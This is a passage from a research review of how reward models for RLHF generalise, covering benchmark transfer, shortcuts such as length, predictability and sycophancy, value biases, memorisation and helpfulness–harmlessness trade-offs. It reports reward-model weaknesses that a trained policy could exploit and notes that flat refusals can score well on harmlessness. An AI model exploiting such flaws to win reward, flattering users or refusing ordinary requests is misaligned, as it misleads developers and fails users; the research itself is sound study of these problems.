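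The reward model's ability to transfer probably doesn't explain all of this. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned aspects of correctness and sound reasoning from its training data. The assistant may also have had much of the mathematical ability already. About 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and coding, whereas open-ended quality kept improving as the researchers added chat prompts. A rough reward may be enough to bring out an existing ability, but it is harder to see how training could produce a good conversational manner if nothing in the reward reflected it.

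### Tests on new prompts

Benchmarks test released reward models more broadly. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is built mostly from real, previously unpublished requests to chatbots. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench, which reused prompts from well-known tests.

Besides using unfamiliar prompts, the second version is harder because it usually has four answers, only one of them correct, while the first had pairs. Guessing therefore gives 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that scores the correct answer higher in 92% of pairs would score it above all three wrong answers only 78% of the time if its mistakes were independent (0.92³). They usually aren't, because a correct answer with an unusually low score may fall below several wrong ones at once, so the drop should be somewhat smaller.

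*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers and on lists in which one answer had to beat at least two others, using the same pool of prompts for both. For the six best models, helpfulness scores were 13 to 18 points lower on the lists, so much of the fall from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 could come from the change in format. There is also some sign of overfitting, because scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Malik and colleagues take this as a hint that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

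The differences between subjects are more informative about transfer. When RewardBench 2 came out, one of the best scalar reward models chose the right answer 96% of the time on safety, 70% on mathematics and 95% when the wrong answers were off topic. It was right only 37% of the time when a request included an exact instruction, such as answering without the letter "u".

Reward models are similarly uneven on RMB, which covers 49 everyday situations, from translation to emotional support. Eurus-RM-7B, a scalar model, got 82% of helpfulness pairs right and 69% of harmlessness pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored close to the top of RewardBench 2 but got only 65% of RMB's helpfulness pairs right. GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels and agreed with human annotators on about three quarters of a sample, so some of the apparent errors may be GPT-4's. Most of the prompts came from a public collection,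 so they may not have been new to the models.

The best overall score on RewardBench 2 was 77.2 at its launch in June 2025, and scores have since risen. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 for a system in which a language model looks up criteria, runs checks and gathers evidence before it decides, and 86.0 when the system also receives material prepared for the individual example. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional scalar model with 8 billion parameters, reached 84.1.

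That scalar model, which Yin and colleagues also used with good results, did badly on a more specialised test despite its strong overall score on RewardBench 2. IF-RewardBench checks whether a reward model can rank several answers by how well they follow detailed instructions. The scalar model's rankings had a correlation of only 0.13 with the correct ones, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary language model acting as a judge and 0.52 for Skill-RM.

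Recent systems handle exact instructions better by checking them instead of relying on a general impression of quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric written for the request, an overall score and code that tests explicit constraints. The combination outperformed both of the language models it used as judges. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a small model that works from rubrics and tools scored 55.0 on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, compared with 41.9 for the best rival tested. But it scored only 85% on ordinary chat in the first RewardBench, while reasoning models eight times its size scored 95%.

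Reward models also tend to be poor at judging answers that must stick to a supplied document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most open models and specialist reward models did barely better than guessing when they compared such answers. Many rated short answers higher even if these left things out, and rated an attempt at an answer above an admission that the document didn't contain one. Training on such comparisons improved most of the results.

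A good benchmark score also isn't enough to predict how useful a reward model will be in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same assistant with 17 reward models. Those scoring from about 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good assistants, as long as they were built on a language model closely related to the assistant and had learned from prompts similar to those used in the assistant's training. If either condition wasn't met, the assistant was markedly worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and train their own version.

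### Cheap and costly shifts

The experiments that include a model trained on the target allow a rough comparison. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the last column shows how much of the accuracy above 50% remains when the model is trained on something other than the target.

| What changes | Trained on the source | Trained on the target | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness dataset | 82% | 84% | 94% |
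| English to Korean, Thai or Chinese | 62% | 66% | 75% |
| Formal to messy English | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Helpfulness dataset | 68% | 76% | 68% |

The language and text-style experiments used a smaller model than the others, so small differences between rows mean little. The averages also hide the worst cases. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data kept only 44%.

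Reward models seem to carry over best when the same standard still applies and only the surface of the text changes, as with translation, news instead of Reddit posts, or harder mathematics. They carry over less well when the new dataset has its own raters, instructions and style of answer. They do worst when a general sense of quality is a poor guide because what counts as good depends on the details of the task, as with exact instructions, whole essays and answers tied to a document.

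This interpretation draws on separate experiments, and the dataset comparisons in particular vary too many things at once to confirm it. The GENIES tests, which use deliberately constructed shifts, come closer to isolating what a reward model has learned from its labels. But even between datasets that are all meant to measure helpfulness, a reward model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Moving from helpfulness to harmlessness, or from either to a person's overall good, also changes the standard by which responses are judged.

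## What standard has a reward model learned?

Suppose that in every pair of answers a developer collects, the better one follows the request more faithfully, is longer, and reads more like something a helpful person would post online. A reward model could fit these labels perfectly by learning any one of these standards, or a blend. Testing it on held-out pairs, or on a new dataset where the same answer still meets all three standards best, wouldn't show which it had learned. The standards favour different answers when a user wants a one-word reply, or when the answer that sounds more helpful ignores the request. Good transfer scores therefore show that the learned standard still predicts the labels on new data, but it may not be the standard the developer intended.

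Real data is less tidy, but the problem remains. *RRM* (2024), which proposes a more robust way to train reward models, gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning answers are the longer ones. A program that only counts words would be 80% accurate on that dataset, which is better than InstructGPT's reward models did on their own raters' choices. The paper also proves that ordinary training can't always tell whether length itself influences the label or merely accompanies a good answer. The other 20% of pairs contradict the length rule, but a large model can memorise them as exceptions and still apply the rule everywhere else.

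### From Python to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built tests to distinguish between standards like these. They were worried about AI systems whose work people can't check. A developer might train a reward model on answers people can check and hope it generalises to the rest, but nobody could measure directly whether it did. So the team made 69 distribution shifts that resemble this problem on a small scale. In most of the answer pairs, one answer clearly follows the instruction and the other clearly doesn't.

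The shifts are either "extreme" or "probing". In an extreme shift, the target differs greatly from the source, for instance in required skill, difficulty or language. In a probing shift, following the instruction conflicts with something else the reward model might have learned to favour, such as agreeing with the user, repeating common human mistakes or picking the longer answer.

Clymer and colleagues turned LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, into reward models. These often did well on the extreme shifts. One trained on Python problems judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy (an appendix gives 90%). Another, trained on easy visual puzzles written out as text, was 75% accurate on much harder ones. These results could mean that the models had learned to recognise whether an answer follows the instruction.

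The probing shifts suggest that reward models trained on ordinary requests and exam questions don't learn to consistently score the reply that follows the instruction higher. One request, in simplified form, is to name an animal that barks, but not in capital letters, even though a reply in capitals would earn $100. The models often gave the higher score to the reply in capitals. Across all the requests of this kind, they did about as well as guessing, so they didn't consistently favour the reply that would earn money either.

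Clymer and colleagues also ran probing tests on models trained on the narrow skills from the extreme family. The table compares the models' accuracy with that of a simple rule, explained below, that always picks the more predictable answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | More predictable answer | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 18% | 95% |
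| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 41% | 94% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12% | 14% | 100% |
| Maths | Rewards for disobeying | 46% | 48% | 92% |
| Visual puzzles | Trick questions | 13% | 37% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 94% | 52% | 97% |

When a request asked for a wrong answer, the Python-trained model usually scored the correct one higher. That preference would be appropriate on an exam and harmless on ordinary history questions. The sycophancy result in the last row shows that failure wasn't inevitable.

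### Why predictable answers scored well

The rule in the table uses LLaMA as it was before any training on ratings. For each answer, it averages the log-probability of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, given the request $x$ and the tokens so far:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The answer with the higher average wins. This favours text that resembles LLaMA's pretraining data, whether or not it does what the user asked.

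Averaged over the shifts, the reward model was 66% accurate at picking the answer that followed the instruction, but it agreed with the predictability rule on 70% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most 66%. Some of the extra agreement could arise because both were more accurate on the same datasets. But within most shifts, the reward model was also more likely to be wrong on the pairs that the rule got wrong.

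Clymer and colleagues largely rule out the possibility that both failed simply because LLaMA lacked the necessary ability. Models trained on the target data were nearly perfect on most shifts, and their performance had almost no correlation with how well the reward model generalised.

It is more plausible that the reward model learned to use predictability as a shortcut. This would have helped in training, since the rule was right on 78% of the training pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. But if so, reward models should share more of the rule's mistakes when the rule fits their training data better, and this correlation was only 0.2. The researchers also trained on datasets where the rule was usually wrong. A reward model that had learned to use predictability should then have started to pick the less predictable answers. Instead, its accuracy on new data no longer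 had any visible relation to the rule's accuracy. This test isn't fully conclusive, because many of those datasets were narrow and had other superficial features the model could have learned.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up on features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and that predictable answers tend to have these features. This would explain how a model could judge history well and still mark down a wrong answer that the user had requested. They consider their evidence for this explanation weak, and they didn't measure such features directly.

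Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. They also made more of the same mistakes as the predictability rule. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

The experiment has other limits. ChatGPT wrote many of the answers, and the training sets had only about 650 examples, far fewer than developers normally use. A small, uniform dataset fits more possible standards than a large, varied one. In most of the shifts that the researchers checked, replacing just six training examples with ones from the target distribution completely changed how the model generalised. But a model trained on pairs where the shorter answer was better still favoured short answers when 10% of its examples came from pairs where the longer one was better.

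### Signs of the same failures in newer models

No one seems to have fully rerun GENIES on current reward models, but other tests check for similar failures. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common English words tended to get higher scores in eight of the ten models, and in seven when the question was about the worst thing ever. After adjusting for how positive each word is, the effect appeared in five models for the greatest thing and eight for the worst. This looks similar to the predictable-text finding, though a common word isn't necessarily a predictable reply.

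Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2. For each of ten language models, they measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They reflect a preference for the style of particular language models, so they don't show whether these reward models still favour predictable text in general.

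The results on sycophancy are closer to those from the GENIES tests. Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model had the highest rate, but one recent model reached 58%. All five also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated outright than to the same answers with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an admission, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

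*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the problem from a reasoning task barely changes reward models' scores for the solutions. The scores seem to depend more on whether a solution is internally consistent than on whether it solves the problem.

Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4 percentage points less accurate on texts in African American Language than on texts in white mainstream English. Preference datasets contain little African American Language, which may explain the drop.

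### Length and format

Raters often like longer answers, so a reward model that favours length is partly reproducing their judgement. That preference becomes a shortcut when length outweighs something the raters would have cared about more. To isolate the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. They compared wrong solutions of about 184 words with correct ones of about 171, and then with padded versions of the correct ones that averaged 477. A model that scored only correctness would do equally well on both comparisons.

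None of the five reward models ignored length. The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but often picked the correct one once it was padded. Several of the newer models became more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for longer answers, and apparently overcorrected.

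Correcting for length can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper argues that reward models rely on several shortcuts, so suppressing one can push a policy in training towards another.

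Benchmarks also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple features that separate right answers from wrong ones. In the part with off-topic wrong answers, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or layout rather than particular words. In the safety part, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the right answer. A leading reward model's near-perfect scores on these two parts may therefore be partly due to layout and apologies. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than guessing when another benchmark, RM-Bench, controls for style in its hard setting.

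### Before and after training

Tests of a finished reward model don't show which of its tendencies came from the ratings. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model. Both were trained on the same three general datasets, but the later version was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each dialogue for 19 features. The ratings were supposed to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model might also learn some of the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

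Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored a harmless answer 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored the harmless answer 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The points it added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure, training on the ratings moved the model towards the intended standard, though it still rewarded eloquence.

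After the model trained on a set of labelled pairs, its agreement with the human labels on those pairs rose from 57% to 74%. It still disagreed with the label on 26% of them, including 8% where it had agreed before this training. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone made the model more likely to disagree with the human labels.

Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues interpret this as a sign of noisy or ambiguous labels. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model are both built from language models, and they could misjudge helpfulness in the same way. People would need to judge the disputed pairs again to decide between these explanations.

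### Values inherited from pretraining

If the ratings are consistent with several standards, something else must determine which one the reward model learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* analyses reward models whose internal representations stay fixed during training, and concludes that how they generalise depends largely on the structure of those representations. The representations come from the underlying language model, so its pretraining should influence the scores where the ratings provide little information.

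In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues looked for this influence in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used psychologists' lists of words about "agency" (individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and "communion" (relationships, such as "love" and "family"). When asked in various ways for the best or greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five about communion and none about agency for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency for Llama-based models.

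The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. To rule out differences in the ratings as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With a dataset of 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

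The gap was also large in a pair of reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method preserves the language model's ability to write text, which may preserve its values too. Representation anchoring also keeps a reward model close to its pretrained version, so it could have the same side effect, though nobody seems to have checked.

One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and scoring "freedom" above "love" may rarely affect how a model scores advice. Raters seldom compare such words, so ratings probably have the least influence here. Still, two developers could buy the same ratings and end up with different standards because they started from different language models.

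Reward models can also agree with one another more than with people. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues compared the ten models' rankings of over 7,000 things and ideas with rankings from a website where 12,515 visitors had voted on pairs of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models averaged 0.55 with one another and 0.29 with the visitors. The visitors ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The visitors saw pictures and had chosen to take part, so their votes are an imperfect measure of human preference.

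### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its ratings by memorising particular pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a preprint from July, measured this on PRISM and on a larger dataset that they call Community. They trained 25 copies of a reward model with 1 billion parameters, leaving each rater's pairs out of five copies. The memorisation score of a pair is

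$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

If the copies of the model that trained on a pair give the right answer an average probability of 0.9, and the other copies give it 0.3, the score is 0.6. This score means the model has learned the pair's label without learning a rule that would have predicted it.

Pairs in which raters chose a short answer or a refusal tended to have high scores. On unseen pairs, the reward models favoured longer, more complex and more compliant answers. They memorised training pairs that contradicted this preference without changing the preference itself, much as a model could do with the 20% of exceptions in *RRM*'s example. This raises accuracy on the training data without making the models any better at identifying when a short answer or a refusal is right.

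In PRISM, the feature most closely associated with memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of the language models that people generally liked. Favouring that style is reasonable on average, but it fails when a weaker language model gives the better answer, and it may be useless for answers from a language model that wasn't in the data.

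In Community, accuracy on held-out pairs was much lower for raters who had at most finished secondary school. Nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the lower accuracy as an artefact of how the dataset was built. These raters may instead have wanted something different from the others, which the reward model had no general rule for predicting. Either way, the model's accuracy on the other raters would have poorly predicted its accuracy on these.

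The reward models also memorised many pairs that should have been easy, in which raters had strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since an ideal model would predict the easy cases from general rules and memorise only the hard ones. The training method used for PRISM took the strength of preference into account, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the training method ignored it.

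The individual scores are noisy because each pair has only five held-out copies, and the links to features such as length are only correlations. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Reducing these errors

Skywork, a developer of open reward models, has released two generations built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the second trained on better data. On *RMGAP* (2026), which pairs each of four differently styled answers with a prompt that asks for that style, the first scored 64.7 and the second 68.0. A model that always favoured one style would do badly on this test, so the gain suggests that better data made the model's scores depend slightly more on what the prompt asks for.

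Developers can also write training pairs to break a shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looked at superficial features of answers and found that the reward model's preference conflicted with that of most people in 39.4% of evaluations. Further training on pairs where the rejected answer had the superficial feature reduced the average mismatch with people by 6.9%. This modest improvement depends on the developer knowing which features to target.

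Changes to training can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a meaningless prefix to the training data as a false clue. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on new data as a result. A model trained to separate the features that determine quality from those that accompany it lost less.

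There is less direct evidence that explicit criteria or written reasoning remove shortcuts. *GRAM* (2025) trained generative and scalar reward models on the same data and found that the generative ones generalised better. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trained a reward model with help from a generative one and reports that the trained model resisted superficial cues on which an ordinary Bradley-Terry model failed. The clearest evidence comes from the test of detailed instructions described earlier. Skill-RM, which looks up explicit criteria, ranked answers in that test far better than a strong scalar model. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the criteria contributed.

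Some shortcuts can be removed after training. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal representations of long correct answers, did the same for short ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed this direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer before computing its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In the older model, this correction cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction reduced the penalty for admitting doubt.

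The method didn't work for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favour answers that agreed with the user, whether the user was wrong or right. Agreeing with the user is often correct, and the models' representations of agreement overlapped with those they used to score answer quality. A correction would have to depend on whether the user is right.

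## Do reward models carry over from one kind of rating to another?

A reward model trained to recognise correct answers may also predict which answers people like, since people usually like correct answers. Researchers can test this by keeping the requests roughly the same and changing what the rating is about. If accuracy on the new ratings is above 50%, the model has learned something that the old and new ratings share. If it is near 50%, what the model learned doesn't help predict the new ratings. If it is well below 50%, the model has learned something that matters to the new raters but scores it the wrong way round, so reversing its choices would beat guessing.

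### From single aspects to overall preference

The smallest change is from rating an answer's qualities to saying which of two answers is better. This change is hard to study because ratings and choices usually come from different people judging different answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both on the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators working for Nvidia read a request and two answers, and rated each answer on a five-point scale for HelpSteer's five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a draw but could reject both answers as invalid.

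Helpfulness ratings and preferences mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference between them. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

One reason is that a five-point scale is coarse. Answers that deserve 2.6 and 3.4 both get a 3, but someone who compares them directly can see which is better. The answers may also differ in something the helpfulness rating leaves out, such as tone.

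Chance may account for some of these preferences too. If three raters have no preference and pick a "slightly better" answer at random, all three agree a quarter of the time. The researchers also had up to five people judge each pair and kept the three most similar judgements, which makes chance agreement more likely because at least three of five random choices between two answers always match. The 45.5% may therefore overstate how often people could tell equally rated answers apart.

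The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared them on RewardBench.

| Trained on | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

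The weighted version multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With that weighting, training on choices worked about as well as training on helpfulness ratings. Training on both gave a slightly higher score, but RewardBench has only 2,985 comparisons, so differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

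Ratings and choices were not fully interchangeable. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on choices inferred from rating differences were worse than those trained on the choices annotators actually made. The main comparison used RewardBench, so it doesn't show how well a model trained only on ratings would predict the annotators' choices.

If people's choices mostly reflect an answer's separate qualities, a reward model could predict a rating for each quality and learn how people combine them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model of this kind called ArmoRM. They started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters and kept it fixed. They added a layer that predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then reads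 the request, without the answer, and decides how much each rating should count. It learned these weights from ten datasets of choices. The score is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x, y)$$

where the weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so $r_i'$ is the predicted rating after subtracting enough of the verbosity rating to remove the correlation.

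Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a maths question, the overall score might give correctness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, and A would score higher, at 0.83 to B's 0.63. For a question about mixing household chemicals, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, and B would score higher, at 0.81 to A's 0.41.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built on. It gained about 11 points on reasoning and 12 on difficult chat comparisons, but did not improve on the benchmark's group of older preference datasets, where it scored 74.3 against 74.9. ArmoRM also had additional training data, so the weights may not explain all of the gains.

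A weighted sum can use only what the ratings measure. If an essay and an outline get the same 19 ratings for the same request, ArmoRM must give them the same score, even if students learn more from the outline. Training the weights on people's choices can teach a reward model how much correctness matters for a given request, but it can't make the model account for a quality that none of the ratings measure.

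### From correctness to liking, and back

Correctness differs from popularity more than ratings of answers differ from choices between those same answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the same reward models on both correctness and popularity. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 judgements by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compared answers from 20 language models. It also contains pairs of one right and one wrong answer to questions that a program can mark, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following exact instructions.

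| | Agrees with visitors' votes | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 65% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 61% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62% | 60% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61% | 63% |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 61% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 56% |
| Always picking the longer answer | 60% | 46% |

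The two accuracies correlate at about 0.7 across the nine reward models, but that correlation depends on Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both tests, and the larger Skywork model, which came last on both. Among the other seven, the correlation is slightly negative, so a developer who picked the model that best predicted votes would have learned little about how well it recognised correct answers.

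Length is one feature that helps predict votes but not correctness. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with more votes than three of the reward models did, but on coding questions it picked the correct answer only 31% of the time. When visitors preferred the shorter answer, the nine reward models agreed with them only about 55% of the time on average. Nemotron did best on these votes, at 63%, though it looks mediocre on the full set.

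The two tests differ in more than the kind of rating. Visitors compared answers from different language models, which often have noticeably different styles. Each right-and-wrong pair came from a single language model, so its answers may have been harder to tell apart. The two columns therefore can't show exactly how much accuracy a reward model loses when answers are judged on correctness instead of on how much people like them.

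People may also like a false answer because they don't check it. Anthropic told the crowdworkers who produced its helpful and harmless data that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour answers with links without learning whether the sources exist.

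Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that Anthropic had written to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the intended answer in 86% of them, and its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, where a user asks how US presidential elections work, it scored a detailed answer with some wrong figures far above a reply in which the assistant admitted not knowing. People had written both replies, so the example was also unlike the AI-written text in the model's training data.

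Creative writing allows the opposite test, in which the answers don't differ in correctness. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models write stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces. They removed texts that had serious grammatical errors, contradicted facts or clearly ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. The researchers used these scores to build WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. In each pair, at least two of three annotators scored the same text higher. They excluded pairs with large differences in length.

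Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, barely better than guessing. By contrast, Ying and colleagues cite 95% accuracy for reward models on the more objective tasks in RewardBench.

The average of 52.7% probably contains an error. Two of the reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying mistake. Leaving out both sets of results raises the average to 54.7%, so the overall finding barely changes. However, RM-Mistral-7B was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, which is well above chance for a test of that size. AceMath-7B, a reward model designed for mathematics, was among the lowest scorers. Some models did far better in one genre than another, but the smallest genres seem to contain only about a dozen pairs, so these differences may be noise.

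Generative reward models that wrote out their reasoning did better. The best of the three reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the best model's success. That model's score shows that the annotators' taste was fairly predictable, so disagreement among them can't be the main reason the scalar models did badly. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those with more explicit reasoning did no better than the rest.

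Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors rather than good writing. Their results fit this explanation, but the benchmark measures one particular taste, because annotators followed a rubric that ranks creative writing above competent writing. Someone who needs a quick thank-you letter may well prefer the competent version, and a reward model that scores poorly on the benchmark could still predict that preference correctly.

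### From helpfulness to harmlessness

The scalar reward models' training was mostly of little help on the writing test, but in Anthropic's early experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models' training led them to the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues collected the two kinds of judgement separately. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse reply.

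The researchers trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 42,000 comparisons, and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did "significantly worse than chance" on the other.

This makes sense given how the crowdworkers behaved. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the reply that follows the request most fully is usually also the most harmful, and a reward model that has learned from helpfulness data to score full answers highly will favour it. A model that has learned from harmlessness data to favour refusals will give a lower score to a full answer, even when the question is an ordinary one.

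The conflict was probably stronger in this data than in everyday use, because crowdworkers were looking for requests where helping would do harm. Still, the result shows that a reward model can be good at predicting one kind of rating and systematically wrong about another. Where the two ratings conflict, improving the model's accuracy on helpfulness could make it less accurate on harm.

Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues weighted each harmlessness comparison ten times as heavily as each helpfulness one, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that the reward models may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. That would also explain why pooling did less damage here than when labels disagree for reasons that aren't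 in the model's input. Here the request itself usually makes it clear which standard applies, as when someone asks for help with a robbery.

Anthropic therefore pooled the two datasets and trained one reward model. Its predicted probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of a model trained on helpfulness alone, because it was somewhat underconfident. In another test, adding human comparisons of summaries to the training data did not reduce accuracy on either the summaries or the original data. Different kinds of rating therefore don't always conflict, and helpfulness and harmlessness were unusual in doing so.

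Meta dealt with the tension by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as described in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the language model of that name. Each model still learned from both kinds of data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data from its safety comparisons and public datasets. It trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10% of the mix.

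Separate scores let a developer weigh helpfulness against safety openly. But both companies needed ratings of harm to train a reward model that scored harm well. If doing a task can conflict with a person's overall good, as helpfulness can with safety, more helpfulness ratings are unlikely to be enough, and developers will also need labels for the person's overall good.

Even a reward model trained on labels about harm may not learn what would be good for someone. Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the model mainly learned what to avoid. Bai and colleagues point out that a flat refusal can score very well by this standard. They wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but the data contained little guidance on how to do that. They recommended that raters in future choose the best reply instead of the worst.

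### From one shared preference to many

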